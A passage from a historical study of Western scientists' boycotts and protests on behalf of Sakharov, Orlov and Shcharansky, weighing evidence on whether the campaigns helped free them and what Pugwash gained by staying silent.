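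### Choosing a sanction after the exile

After Sakharov was exiled to Gorky, people who had held back joined the boycott. On 23 January 1980 Samuel Rosen, a New York surgeon famous for an operation that cured a form of deafness, resigned from the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences. Six days later two members of Congress, George Brown and Harold Hollenbeck, introduced a resolution to bar Soviet scientists from non-essential official visits to the United States for a year. Brown wanted individual Americans to decide by their own conscience whether to travel to the Soviet Union.

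In *FAS Adopts Sakharov* (1980), the Federation of American Scientists urged scientists to adopt Sakharov, the first time it had suggested one person as a general cause. Signers pledged to refuse official exchanges between the United States and the Soviet Union, in either direction, until he was released from exile. They could still see Soviet friends and swap reprints. The Federation argued that Soviet officials would find individual refusals harder to dismiss than a government embargo, because nobody could plausibly blame thousands of separate decisions on a few hostile politicians.

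The Federation polled 1,280 members of the National Academy to show that scientists would sign. Members could choose among several responses, from staying out of the matter to cutting off federal money for exchanges. Some 260 answered within about eight days. Three-quarters of them took the pledge, half were ready to cut off the federal money, and only a handful thought scientists should stay out.

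Four-fifths of the members polled did not reply, so the 75 per cent who took the pledge were about 15 per cent of those polled. People who felt strongly were probably more likely to reply. The result does not show that most members of the National Academy favoured a boycott, though it is still impressive for such a staid institution.

### The worldwide moratorium

SOS added Sakharov's name to its own and sought signatures abroad. Philip Siegelman, a political scientist and the group's secretary, had the new pledge printed in an American political science journal as *Scientists and Engineers Pledge Moratorium on Behalf of Colleagues* (1980). Signers promised a moratorium on professional cooperation with Soviet science, and specifically not to "visit the Soviet Union or welcome Soviet scientists and engineers" into their laboratories. The moratorium ran from 12 May 1980, the fourth anniversary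 of the Moscow Helsinki Group, until the end of a conference in Madrid to review compliance with the Helsinki Final Act. The pledge allowed personal communication to promote human rights and world peace.

The new pledge was to last until the end of the Madrid conference, whether or not anyone was released. Pripstein described it as a six-month moratorium in The Christian Science Monitor's *US Scientists toughen stance on Soviet 'rights' violations*. But the conference did not open until November 1980 and lasted until September 1983, so a signer who kept strictly to the pledge stayed away for more than three years.

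By Sessler's count, 7,900 scientists in 44 countries signed the pledge. Rhéaume, who worked in the group's archives, also gives a figure of nearly 8,000 in 44 countries. Most of the signers probably had no Soviet trip to cancel, since even in 1975, the busiest year for the official agreements, only 2,284 people travelled in both directions combined. Scientists with no Soviet contacts gave up almost nothing by signing. The signatures that mattered most to Moscow came from people like Flory, whom it wanted as speakers, and from the heads of laboratories that Soviet scientists wanted to visit.

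Besides collecting signatures, SOS tried to get international conferences moved out of the Soviet Union and demonstrated against visiting Soviet scientists who had led campaigns against Sakharov. In 1984, when the Soviet authorities would not let Elena Bonner go abroad for medical treatment, SOS recruited 55 Western scientists who offered to stay in the Soviet Union as a guarantee that her trip would be purely medical.

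### What the National Academy suspended

Handler was in China when he heard about the exile. He told Congress on 31 January that he was "sorely pressed to find any justification for merely proceeding as usual". He said the National Academy would postpone joint seminars but leave individual visits to each scientist's conscience. Two Americans about to leave for the Soviet Union had just telephoned him. One asked what he would do in their place, and Handler said he would not go.

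The Academy's council made this official at the end of February, by ten votes to three. For six months, the Academy would hold no joint symposia, seminars or workshops with the Soviet Academy and start no new initiatives with it. Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980) reported that some of the three dissenters had probably wanted tougher measures. The first meeting affected was a laser conference in Arizona, only days away, to which the organisers had invited twenty Americans and fifteen Soviets. Three smaller meetings also fell within the six months.

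The Academy's modest exchange of individual scientists, about thirty a year in each direction, continued. The suspension stopped the events at which the two academies appeared together in public but left most of the research alone. Handler wanted to keep the arrangements for cooperation in place so that he could restart them one day. A critic could fairly call this a gesture, and a few journalists noticed that the council was announcing what Handler had already told Congress. But Handler had been warning Soviet officials since 1973 that American scientists would lose patience, and if nothing had happened in 1980, nobody in Moscow would have taken the next warning seriously.

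The six months ran out in August with Sakharov still in Gorky. It is unclear what the council decided when it reviewed the suspension. But a plan for a joint working group on arms control, which Handler and Alexandrov had tentatively agreed on in September 1979, did go ahead. Although the National Academy was prepared to cancel a laser conference over Sakharov, it created its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980, and the committee began regular meetings with Soviet academicians on nuclear weapons the following year.

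### The case against a boycott

As president of the American Physical Society, Herman Feshbach argued against a boycott in *Let's not boycott Soviet physicists*, an editorial in the March 1980 issue of *Physics Today*. He did not sympathize with the Soviet authorities, and had tried to bring Sakharov to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1973.

His main argument was that a boycott would give physicists little leverage. Washington had already embargoed grain, stopped technology exchange and pulled out of the Moscow Olympics, and he thought a boycott in basic physics would be a "minor perturbation" by comparison. He also believed that hardliners were taking over in Moscow and that they cared less about scientific cooperation than their predecessors had. Cutting ties would hurt American physicists and cut them off from the more liberal people in Soviet society.

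He may have been right that the leverage had shrunk. Flory's telephone calls and the *Pravda* article both came before the invasion of Afghanistan, when Moscow still valued détente. But a boycott by scientists was a different sort of pressure from a grain embargo. Soviet officials could blame an embargo on Jimmy Carter, but they would find it harder to explain to their own physicists why people whose papers those physicists admired no longer wanted to visit.

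Feshbach, the best-known opponent of a boycott, still wanted American physicists to condemn the treatment of Sakharov directly to their Soviet counterparts, both when planning joint meetings and at the meetings themselves. He also wanted to hold joint meetings only where both sides had something serious to contribute. His position matters for judging Pugwash because he was asking scientists to complain while continuing to meet, which Pugwash's leaders avoided doing.

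Turchin, by now a professor in New York, disagreed with Feshbach about who the liberals in Moscow were and what helped them. In testimony that the Federation of American Scientists reprinted, he argued that Soviet "doves" were simply the officials who advised caution because they thought the West might hit back. They did not need reassurance about Western intentions, he said, and every Western concession proved them wrong and strengthened the hawks. His argument fits the invasion of Afghanistan, but he had no more access to the Politburo's discussions than Feshbach did. A Soviet hawk could also have pointed to a Western boycott as proof that cooperation with capitalists never lasted.

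Scientists also disagreed about the value of scientific contact. Feshbach thought that people fully understood an idea only by talking to whoever had it. Turchin replied that Soviet researchers learned mostly from journals, which the boycott did not affect. If so, stopping the visits would hardly damage Soviet science, but Turchin argued that it would still trouble the government by damaging its prestige and depriving it of foreign travel as a reward for obedient scientists. That is plausible, and Sakharov had made the same point about travel.

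The strongest moral objection to a boycott is that it punishes people for what their government does. The SOS pledge shut every Soviet scientist out of a signer's laboratory, even Pyotr Kapitsa, who had refused to sign the 1973 letter. Flory told Congress that losing foreign contacts would hurt Russian scientists' morale, and he counted this as part of the pressure. Turchin thought that those who could travel had mostly earned the privilege by conforming. Some had, but people conformed for many reasons, and a young physicist who stayed quiet to protect his family was not responsible for Sakharov's exile to Gorky. Adoption was gentler because a scientist who adopted a colleague could turn away an official delegation and still receive a friend.

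### Turchin and Handler on Hamburg

The Helsinki Final Act had provided for a meeting of scientists from the signatory states, and West Germany was to host it in Hamburg in February 1980 as the Scientific Forum. Turchin urged a boycott in a letter to *Physics Today* that January, before Sakharov's exile. He accepted that protesting at an ordinary scientific conference did some good, but argued that the Forum was a political event meant to continue the Helsinki process, and the Soviet government had imprisoned the people who monitored that process. Scientists who attended would be approving the process as it stood. He expected the few who spoke out to get a weak resolution at best, after which Soviet newspapers would boast that the world's scientists supported Moscow.

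Handler, who was to lead the American delegation, answered in the same issue. He was glad that some scientists were boycotting, because they strengthened the position of those who could deliver the complaint "face to face". But he argued that a complete boycott would leave nobody to deliver it. "If we stop talking, we will have given up," he wrote. He also accused Turchin of letting one subject crowd out everything else between the two countries. That charge was unfair, because it was hard to hold a meeting about the Helsinki Final Act without raising the imprisonment of people who had tried to enforce it.

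In Moscow, Dzhermen Gvishiani, the head of the Soviet delegation, had suggested to Handler that they keep to the scientific programme. Handler replied that the science was only a pretext for the real agenda. Two of his delegates, Flory and the biochemist Christian Anfinsen, had signed the SOS pledge. They evidently thought they could refuse ordinary cooperation and still go to Hamburg to complain.

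The Forum lasted two weeks. The head of the Italian delegation said he could not go back to Rome and tell his colleagues that nobody had discussed the dissidents because "they did not appear in the agenda". Forty-nine Western delegates cabled the Soviet leadership to ask for Sakharov's release. The Soviet side and its allies fought over every word of the final statement, and the delegates agreed on it at five in the morning on 3 March. The statement did not mention Sakharov, but it called "respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms by all states" one of the foundations of scientific cooperation.

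Turchin had a point about the text, which was general, freed nobody, and was not much stronger than what the Pugwash Council said at Banff the next year. But he was wrong about the rest of the meeting. Whole delegations complained, not just a few individuals, and senior Soviet academicians had to listen.

The bargaining also shows that attending and boycotting were not entirely opposed, since scientists could attend a meeting and still refuse an agreement. According to a report in *Chemical & Engineering News*, which the U.S. House of Representatives reprinted, the Western delegates preferred no agreement to one that left out human rights, while the Soviet delegates apparently had orders to bring an agreement home. The Westerners got their sentence because they were willing to leave without an agreement, and Pugwash's Western members could have done the same. Hamburg also suggests that Soviet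 scientists would not always walk out when Sakharov was named, though Moscow had a special reason to keep them there because the Madrid conference was coming up in November.

### Did a boycott isolate the dissidents?

Many scientists worried that a boycott would cut off the people it was meant to help. This concern did not apply to Orlov in his camp or Sakharov in Gorky, because foreign scientists could not visit them anyway. Turchin argued more generally that scientists whom the state never let travel had nothing to lose if official exchanges ended. Sakharov and Meiman's letter suggests that many dissidents agreed.

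The refuseniks complicate the case for a boycott, because their seminars in private flats depended partly on foreign visitors, who brought news of current research and some protection. The mathematician Joel Lebowitz, of Rutgers University, slipped into the country with a tourist group in 1978 to see persecuted colleagues. When the French physicist Paul Kessler went to Kiev to visit refuseniks in April 1980, four thugs beat him up, taking care not to hurt him badly. He concluded that they worked for the KGB and meant to frighten him. The authorities evidently disliked such visits, which is a reason to think the visits were useful.

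The SOS pledge allowed personal communication for the sake of human rights, but it explicitly ruled out visiting the Soviet Union, so a signer who took it literally could not attend the refuseniks' seminars. Chamberlain's hope that other scientists would go instead was a partial answer. The Federation's pledge was another, because it ruled out only official exchanges and left people free to travel privately. A boycott on those terms could hurt the Soviet Academy while still letting foreign scientists attend the seminars.

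Opponents of the boycott also feared that cutting scientific ties would make nuclear war more likely. Turchin thought even partial success on human rights would do more for peace than treaties Moscow did not keep. Most other campaigners did not want to take the risk and wrote exceptions into their pledges.

### France and Britain

French scientists were early to threaten a boycott. On 20 September 1973 nine of them, including the Nobel laureates Alfred Kastler, François Jacob, André Lwoff and Jacques Monod, sent Sakharov a telegram saying that if he lost his freedom, it would become morally impossible for them to work with Soviet colleagues under the Soviet government's auspices. He had still not received it four weeks later, and Rhéaume suspects that the KGB intercepted it. The signatories also took a risk at home, because much of the French left was reluctant to criticise Moscow. The mathematician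 Laurent Schwartz, who had campaigned against the wars in Algeria and Vietnam, said that many people in France did not want to know what was happening in the Soviet Union.

French mathematicians and physicists later formed their own committees. By July 1979, about 400 French and 100 Australian scientists had taken pledges similar to the American ones. By the following spring, nearly 1,000 scientists in the two countries had done so.

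Rhéaume describes Britain as hesitant. British scientists helped refuseniks a good deal, and Ziman's work shaped SOS, but the British were less inclined to organise their own campaign. John Charap, a London physicist active on behalf of Soviet colleagues, recalled that any coordination with the Americans came through SOS, which was much better at sending out bulletins and press cuttings. The British delegates to Hamburg told Handler beforehand that they would do whatever the Americans did. Ziman did have a good retort to quiet diplomacy. He asked what sort of negotiator promises to keep silent in return for an agreement that mainly benefits the other side.

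### Where Pugwash stood

None of the pledges targeted Pugwash. The Federation of American Scientists exempted contacts aimed at settling questions of war and peace, "such as Pugwash conferences", and added that these mattered more as the Cold War worsened. It also saw a use for "having some scientists go and complain, even as others refuse". Rotblat was therefore right to tell his colleagues at Rehovot that the Federation had exempted Pugwash, although it also expected complaints from those who went.

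The SOS pledge did not mention Pugwash, but its exception for world peace would have covered most of what Pugwash did. A signer could have attended every Pugwash annual conference during the moratorium, since none of them took place in the Soviet Union. Turchin went further than either group. He wanted to suspend all contacts for a year, which taken literally would have included Pugwash, though he did not single it out. Flory wanted future cooperation to depend on meetings being free of secret police and participants being chosen only for their scientific merit, and Pavlichenko would presumably have failed both conditions.

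Some people belonged to both camps. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who attended Pugwash meetings for many years, was among the National Academy members who took the Federation's pledge. Klaus Gottstein, who came nearest to Sakharov's view at Rehovot, had been executive secretary of the Hamburg Forum. Edoardo Amaldi, a leading figure in Italian Pugwash, defended campaigning for a few well-known prisoners such as Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky, which he thought worked much better than impersonal declarations.

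At the 1973 Pugwash conference in Finland, Stone had used a tribute to two dead Soviet academicians, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, to defend Sakharov. In the Federation's newsletter that October, he wrote that it had been right to put peace first during the worst of the cold war, but that détente left more room to defend the freedom of colleagues abroad.

The boycotters could have caused Pugwash much more trouble. Markov and Reutov had signed the 1973 letter, so they would have been obvious targets for an SOS demonstration, but there is no known protest against them at a Pugwash meeting.

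## Did the protests help to free Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky?

All three men went free in 1986, about eight years after SOS began asking scientists to withhold cooperation from the Soviet Union. Shcharansky and Orlov left the country under deals between Moscow and Western governments. Sakharov went home to Moscow after a telephone call from Mikhail Gorbachev. Soviet documents published since then show some of the reasoning behind Sakharov's return and make it likely that Western protest helped, but they contain very little about scientists in particular.

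### Two deals and a telephone call

Shcharansky was freed first. On 11 February 1986, after nearly nine years of a thirteen-year sentence, he walked across the Glienicke Bridge from East Germany into West Berlin. The East released him and three men it held as Western spies in exchange for five people the West held as Eastern spies. The Americans had him cross before the other three because they had always denied that he was a spy. He flew to Israel the same day.

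Orlov's release was part of a deal that settled an unrelated espionage dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union. In August 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the United Nations, and a week later the KGB arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist in Moscow. The two governments reached a settlement at the end of September. Both men went home, and the Soviet side agreed to let Orlov leave as well. He had finished his seven years in the camps and still had more than two years of Siberian exile to serve. The Soviet authorities took away his citizenship and put him on a plane to New York on 5 October.

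Sakharov's case was different because the leadership would not let him go abroad. On 15 December 1986 workmen installed a telephone in his flat in Gorky. Gorbachev rang the next day to say that he and Elena Bonner, who had been sentenced to exile there in 1984, could return to Moscow. They arrived on 23 December.

The fact that a prisoner was freed in an exchange doesn't explain why anyone wanted him included. Shcharansky's wife, Jewish organisations and members of Congress had campaigned for him for years, and by 1986 American negotiators knew who he was without hearing it from physicists. Orlov was much less famous outside physics, and his fellow physicists had done a good deal to keep his case known, so they plausibly contributed more to his release than to Shcharansky's. Finding out would require American records showing who put Orlov's name forward and who had been lobbying that person.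 Even so, Orlov might have spent another winter in Siberia if Daniloff had not been arrested.

### The Politburo in August 1985

The most revealing Soviet document is a record of a Politburo meeting on 29 August 1985, five months after Gorbachev took power. A Russian newspaper published it in October 1992, and Perspective's *From the Database* (1992) carried an English translation the following month. Another translation is in the Wilson Center's *Meeting of the Politburo of the CC CPSU*. The record is a set of working notes, so it may omit things that people said.

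Sakharov had written to Gorbachev in July to ask that Bonner be allowed to go abroad for medical treatment. Nobody at the meeting proposed ending his exile. They discussed how the West would react to letting Bonner go or refusing, and Gorbachev asked which would hurt them more. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, thought they would gain politically by letting her go. Mikhail Zimyanin, a Central Committee secretary, called her "a beast in a skirt, an imperialist plant".

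Gorbachev was soon to meet President Mitterrand of France and President Reagan. The approaching summits made the Soviet leadership pay attention to the case, but also gave it a reason not to be seen giving way. Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, wanted a decision at once, because one made just before or just after the meetings would look like a concession. Pyotr Demichev wanted to wait until the meetings were over, since Bonner might start a noisy campaign in the West.

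The notes do not mention Western scientists. When Chebrikov predicted who would lobby for Sakharov if Bonner stayed abroad, he named Western officials and "even some representatives of the communist party". The only scientists anyone considered using were Soviet ones, and Zimyanin suggested they could make "the appropriate statements" against Bonner. If the boycott had seriously worried Soviet leaders, this meeting would have been a natural occasion to raise it. But the subject was a medical trip, and short notes from one meeting cannot show that the Politburo never discussed the boycott.

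### The paper that preceded the call

The document closest to Sakharov's release is a secret paper of 9 December 1986, a week before Gorbachev's call. Its signatories were Chebrikov, the Politburo member Yegor Ligachev, and Gury Marchuk, the new president of the Soviet Academy. They recommended Sakharov's return because it would have "fewer political costs now than his continued isolation in Gorky", according to the translation in the Bukovsky Archive's *Release Sakharov & Bonner* (2017).

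The signatories gave several reasons for letting Sakharov return to Moscow. If he stayed in Gorky, he might resume what they called anti-Soviet activities. In Moscow he might be drawn into scientific work, which would be useful and keep him busy. He had said he was ready to give up his public activities if he returned, and the signatories wrote that they would like to believe him, though they plainly did not. They expected foreign journalists and dissidents to fill his flat, and left the KGB to deal with that. They also mentioned "the continuing interest in the West in the so-called 'Sakharov problem'".

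That last phrase is the best documentary support for the view that protest helped. In August 1985 Chebrikov had told the Politburo that Sakharov had largely lost his standing as a political figure and was saying nothing new. If the West had reached the same conclusion, keeping him in Gorky would have done the Soviet leadership little political harm. Sixteen months later, Chebrikov signed a paper that listed the West's persistent interest among the reasons to bring him back. Scientists had helped keep up that interest, along with governments, journalists, human rights organisations and Sakharov's family.

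Marchuk's signature is of interest because, as president of the Soviet Academy, he was better placed than anyone else in the Soviet leadership to say how the boycott was harming Soviet laboratories. The published text does not mention such harm, but the translation is abridged, and Marchuk could have raised the point with Gorbachev or Ligachev in person. A memorandum from the Soviet Academy asking the Party to free Sakharov so that exchanges could resume would be strong evidence that the boycott helped, but none has come to light.

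### Where Western scientists do appear

The catalogue of KGB and Party papers in the Bukovsky Archive's *3.4 — ANDREI SAKHAROV* shows that some scientists' appeals reached the Central Committee. On 12 September 1985, two weeks after the Politburo meeting, the Committee's International Department produced an eleven-page file about a letter French academicians had sent to the Soviet Academy in defence of Sakharov, Shcharansky and Sergei Kovalev. Officials in Moscow would have had a practical reason to take an interest, since Gorbachev was due in Paris in early October.

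The file shows that a letter addressed to the Soviet Academy could end up with the Party officials who handled foreign policy. We can't infer from the file's length whether they were planning to make concessions or to dismiss the letter. The titles of the KGB's papers from 1984 to 1986 suggest that it was mostly busy with publicity, including denying foreign reports that Sakharov and Bonner were in poor health, countering Western propaganda about him, and following Bonner's visits to heads of state. None of the titles mentions a private approach by an officer of Pugwash.

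A report from 28 December 1981 mentions Pugwash. Sakharov was in hospital after a hunger strike, and according to the catalogue, the authorities decided to keep him there longer "to prevent his participation in the Pugwash Conference". He could not have left Gorky anyway, so they presumably feared he would send it a message. The KGB evidently cared what Western scientists heard from Sakharov, and in this case its concern kept him longer in a hospital he wanted to leave.

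### The hunger strikes

Sakharov's hunger strikes got results more directly than anything else he or his supporters did, but he held them to win other people's freedom. The 1981 strike lasted about two and a half weeks before the authorities gave in and let his daughter-in-law join her husband abroad. The French physicist Louis Michel told Rhéaume that this was the first time a Soviet citizen had made the regime yield.

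Foreign scientists added to the pressure on the Soviet authorities. Michel and the astrophysicist Jean-Claude Pecker came to Moscow on tourist visas during the hunger strike. They could not see Sakharov, but they met Anatoly Alexandrov, then president of the Soviet Academy, and warned him that scientific relations with France might suffer. In January Sakharov thanked them for "great efforts". It is hard to say how much they contributed to the result, since the prospect of a Nobel laureate starving to death was frightening enough on its own.

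Sakharov's second hunger strike, in 1984, failed. Hospital staff force-fed him, and Bonner stayed in Gorky. He tried again in 1985 and was in hospital refusing food when the Politburo met that August. The meeting notes do not mention the hunger strike, only that Chebrikov told his colleagues Sakharov had been losing weight and doctors were testing him for cancer. Either Chebrikov was keeping the hunger strike from them, or they all knew and nobody thought it worth writing down. By 12 October Bonner had promised in writing not to meet the foreign press during her treatment, and she left for Italy and the United States in December.

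Sakharov was not on hunger strike in December 1986, so fasting did not directly cause his own release. But the leadership had learned that he would risk his life, and that they might be held responsible for his death if they kept him in Gorky. That risk must have seemed greater after 8 December, when the dissident writer Anatoly Marchenko died in prison following a long hunger strike. The paper recommending Sakharov's return is dated the next day, but officials had probably been working on it for longer, and the published text does not mention Marchenko. If medical reports on Sakharov from that autumn reached Gorbachev, they would help to show how much the fear of another death influenced the decision.

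### Why not sooner?

By the end of 1979 about 2,400 American scientists had pledged to join the SOS boycott, but the Politburo still exiled Sakharov to Gorky. He remained there for the rest of Leonid Brezhnev's rule and all of Yuri Andropov's and Konstantin Chernenko's.

This was not because scientists had signed and then carried on as before. Rhéaume cites SOS's count that 783 American scientists attended meetings in the Soviet Union in 1979, but only 72 in the first half of 1980. The number of Soviet scientists travelling to the United States fell from 662 to 117. Even if the half-year figures are doubled, the drop is steep. But the US government was cutting exchanges over Afghanistan at the same time, and we can't tell from these figures how many scientists stayed home for Sakharov and how many because their programme had lost its funding.

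It is even harder to tell how much the boycott harmed Soviet science. Andrew Sessler and a colleague at Berkeley, Rita La Brie, counted citations of 58 leading Soviet journals. These fell by 11 per cent between 1975 and 1981, while citations of other journals rose by 12 per cent. Sessler was careful not to attribute the fall to the boycott. The best Soviet researchers might have moved into secret military work, for instance, or the institutes might have been shutting out able people because of their ethnic origin. Most of the period also came before the worldwide moratorium of 1980.

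Pressure that had been in place for years cannot by itself explain why Sakharov was freed in December 1986. Gorbachev, the new leader, had different aims from his predecessors. He needed educated people at home to believe in his reforms and Western governments to believe that he was a different sort of Soviet leader. Sakharov could be useful for both, particularly as he had criticised Reagan's plan for missile defence. On 3 January 1987 The Spectator (1987) listed other recent signs of change, such as a Politburo demand in October that nobody interfere in criminal trials. It described the aim so far as "mitigation, rather than liberalisation", but said that freeing Sakharov had given the process "a new twist".

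Even Sessler gave Moscow some of the credit at the time, saying that the Soviet authorities had begun to deal with some of the problems on their own (Mervis, *Sakharov Release May Bolster Ties with West, Say Activists*). Early in 1987 the authorities pardoned well over a hundred political prisoners, most of whom had no foreign academy supporting them. The pardons look more like a change of policy than a series of concessions to particular campaigns.

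The boycott may still have helped. A leader who does not care about his reputation abroad can ignore pressure for years, but the same pressure may work on a successor who does care. On this view, the boycotters had to keep drawing attention to Sakharov's case until someone in Moscow had a reason to settle it, and the seven-year delay is about what one would expect. But this explanation would fit almost any delay. It would be more convincing if notes by Gorbachev or his aides showed that he considered what scientists in particular would do.

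Some evidence also suggests that Moscow did not free Sakharov to get its exchanges back. The American and Soviet governments signed a new agreement on scientific, educational and cultural exchanges at their Geneva summit in November 1985, when all three men were still confined. Individual scientists could still refuse to take part, and many did, but Moscow had begun to recover official cooperation more than a year before it freed Sakharov.

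### Rhéaume's claim

Rhéaume writes in the English abstract of his thesis that Western scientists' protests "would play a crucial role in Sakharov's release". The evidence does not support this claim if "crucial" means that Sakharov would otherwise have stayed in Gorky. The paper of December 1986 shows that Western interest in general was one consideration among several. Nobody has produced a Soviet document that gives the boycott as a reason.

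Rhéaume had excellent sources for what the scientists did, including the files of SOS and dozens of interviews. He mostly interviewed Western scientists who had taken part in the campaigns, and the others were mainly Soviet émigrés and keepers of Sakharov's papers. They could tell him what they had done and hoped for, but they had not attended Politburo meetings. He knew this was a gap, and in his conclusion he suggested that somebody compare the scientists' actions with Soviet reactions, using the archives of the Party, the KGB and the Soviet Academy.

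Several of his own witnesses claimed less than he did. Michel thought that he and his colleagues had individually played a "negligible" part in the final release, and that the great number of people who supported Sakharov had mattered more. Georges Waysand, another French physicist, said the main result had been to prevent the worst. Lawrence Cranberg, a physicist in Texas, campaigned for Sakharov and was disgusted by how few Americans had joined the moratorium, but he doubted that anyone could tell whether boycotts worked. He said their chief merit was perhaps to relieve the consciences of those who took part.

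A more modest version of Rhéaume's claim is easy to accept. Scientists probably made it more politically damaging to keep Sakharov in Gorky, and Gorbachev, who was weighing that damage, decided to release him. Boris Altshuler, a physicist and former dissident who worked closely with Sakharov, makes a similar point in *Andrei Sakharov's 100th Anniversary* (2021), where he writes that the achievement of the Soviet human rights movement was to turn the attention of "the world's Big Politics to the suffering of individuals". Scientists could not trade a spy for Shcharansky or hold a summit with Gorbachev, but they could help make sure that the politicians who did had heard of the prisoners.

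### Protection before release

Waysand's claim that protest prevented worse treatment has better support than the claim about release, beginning with the events of 1973. On 15 August 1973 a deputy prosecutor general, Mikhail Malyarov, summoned Sakharov and reproached him for an interview he had given to Swedish television. Sakharov took this as intimidation and held a press conference. The academicians' letter and the press campaign followed. Prosecution would have been the obvious next step, but it never came. Hedrick Smith, an American correspondent in Moscow, concluded that the Kremlin had judged the consequences of going further too damaging.

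Handler's cables were one reason for Moscow to hold back, but there were others. The city was about to host a World Congress of Peace-Loving Forces, and on 21 October the KGB warned the Central Committee that people might use it to defend Sakharov, according to the Bukovsky Archive. So a trial that autumn would have been awkward whatever American scientists did. Soviet academicians may also have protected him a little. Alex Shtromas, an émigré scholar, said that the first draft of their letter had called for Sakharov's expulsion from the Soviet Academy, and that they had refused to sign until that demand was removed. Some signatories later said they had been told that the letter was the only way to keep him out of prison, which may be true, though anyone ashamed of signing would have wanted to believe it.

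Lesser-known people had similar stories. Altshuler thought the KGB had never beaten him up because it knew his friends abroad would raise the alarm. Yves Quéré, of the French Academy of Sciences, reported that Soviet colleagues had told him any letter or parcel from abroad could improve a prisoner's treatment in the camps. These accounts are better evidence than guesses about the Politburo, because prisoners could see for themselves when the guards' behaviour changed.

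Few Soviet prisoners had more scientists writing letters for them than Orlov did, but the letters did not ensure decent treatment. *Yuri Orlov* (1997), published by the Committee of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigned for him throughout, says that he spent nearly half of his camp term in punishment cells and solitary confinement. He might have fared even worse without the letters. Protests did not always shorten sentences either. Kovalev was one of the first prisoners whose cases the US National Academy's human rights committee took up, and he served all ten years of his sentence.

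### Did the protests do harm?

Handler worried that foreign governments, unable to punish American scientists, might take revenge on the people those scientists were trying to help. The Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev thought something similar had happened to Sakharov. He believed that Brezhnev never forgave Sakharov for winning the Nobel Peace Prize, and that this was the real reason for the cruelty that followed. Sagdeev knew the Soviet elite well, but he was guessing at a motive, and the Politburo did not exile Sakharov until more than four years after the prize. The invasion of Afghanistan better explains the timing.

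The boycott also hurt ordinary Soviet researchers. In the early 1980s, some reported getting only a tenth as many articles from the West as a few years before. If that was typical, Valentin Turchin had been too optimistic when he argued that a boycott would leave Soviet scientists with the journals they needed. It probably was not typical of the large institutes, which had libraries. The shortage would have mattered most to people who relied on foreign friends to post them reprints, including refuseniks who had lost their jobs.

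The police had isolated Sakharov himself. When he got back to Moscow, he told reporters that for seven months he and Bonner had spoken to almost no one, apart from one or two people they were allowed to talk to in the street. *Unrepentant Sakharov returns to Moscow* (1986), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, also reports that he called Afghanistan the most painful point of Soviet foreign policy. He had been back in Moscow for about a day, and the doubt expressed in the December paper that he would keep quiet had proved right.

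Sakharov's isolation from Soviet colleagues began long before Gorky. Smith thought that although Sakharov had won in 1973, the press campaign had left many scientists thinking him odd and unpredictable. The London physicist John Charap said that from 1975 Sakharov lived in a sort of quarantine inside his own institute. His colleagues avoided him mainly because of the Soviet press, though foreign honours may have made him seem even more remote to them.

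### What the released scientists said

All three men were grateful for the protests. Sakharov told an SOS colleague early in 1987 that the group was admirable and trustworthy and had done a great deal for his cause. When he visited the US National Academy in November 1988, he said it had supported him unequivocally while many Soviet scientists were denouncing him, and that he would never let himself forget it. Sidney Drell recalled that Sakharov believed constant attention from Western scientists had stopped the authorities from quietly getting rid of dissidents. Orlov wrote in his memoirs that protest inside the country would have been futile without pressure from abroad. In 1998 he, Shcharansky and Bonner all supported the nomination of Morris Pripstein, the head of SOS, for a human rights award.

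Bonner was grateful too, but she thought the big Western scientific societies could have done more. That criticism makes her praise for SOS more credible.

Rhéaume asked André Guinier, who had chaired the French Academy's committee on persecuted scientists, about the committee's influence. Guinier said that dissidents had told him its interventions were decisive, but he wondered how to separate their real effect from polite gratitude. His doubt is fair when it comes to why the prisoners were released, since they had little way of knowing, but they knew better what help had reached them. While Orlov was in Siberia, the Committee of Concerned Scientists helped to pay for his membership of the American Physical Society and his subscriptions to its journals. Soon after his release, he was working as a physicist at Cornell.

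## What did Pugwash gain and lose by keeping quiet?

Pugwash's leaders stayed out of the campaign for Sakharov, and their Soviet colleagues kept coming to meetings. The first fourteen Geneva workshops on nuclear forces in Europe spanned almost exactly the years of his exile. The first ended two days before police stopped him in a Moscow street, and the fourteenth ended on 14 December 1986, the day before workmen installed the telephone on which Gorbachev would call him. If Pugwash gained anything by its silence, it should show in what these workshops achieved.

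### What the workshops proposed

In December 1979 NATO responded to the SS-20, a new Soviet missile aimed at Western Europe, by deciding to station 572 new American warheads there while offering to negotiate. The warheads would be carried on 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles. Pugwash's workshops drew people who knew the subject and had access to governments. Valentin Falin of the Central Committee came to the first two, and his colleagues Kobysh and Zagladin came to later ones. In December 1983 the participants included Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary, and generals from both sides.

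Their main proposal, which hardly changed between meetings, was that both sides should stop adding missiles while they negotiated. Some participants also tried to work out what a treaty might contain. In a paper for the second workshop, Calogero and Rotblat suggested that NATO put no missiles in Europe that could hit the heart of the Soviet Union, and that the Soviet Union not deploy a force with many accurate warheads. By December 1980 Calogero had added numbers, which he summarised in Pugwash's July 1981 newsletter. Both sides would give up cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres. The Soviet Union would also stop at 150 to 200 SS-20s, so that its medium-range missiles carried no more warheads in total than before.

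The standstill would have preserved a Soviet lead over NATO. By Calogero's figure, the Soviet Union was deploying one SS-20 a week, while NATO had none of its new missiles in place. Calogero admitted this but thought the standstill worth accepting, since Western Europe had lived with a similar imbalance for about twenty years.

He was equally blunt about Moscow. He recalled that before NATO's decision, Soviet colleagues had called a moratorium unbalanced because it would interrupt a deployment on their side and nothing on NATO's. Brezhnev himself proposed one in February 1981, too late to prevent the decision. So Western participants had apparently suggested the idea when it might have made a difference, to well-connected Soviet colleagues who rejected it.

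After the December 1981 workshop, Pugwash also published a table of both sides' missiles and aircraft in Europe, using figures the participants had settled on in discussion. The editor thought the table significant because the Soviet figures were new. The Soviet government published little about its weapons, so this was a modest gain from having Soviet participants there.

### Did any government act on the advice?

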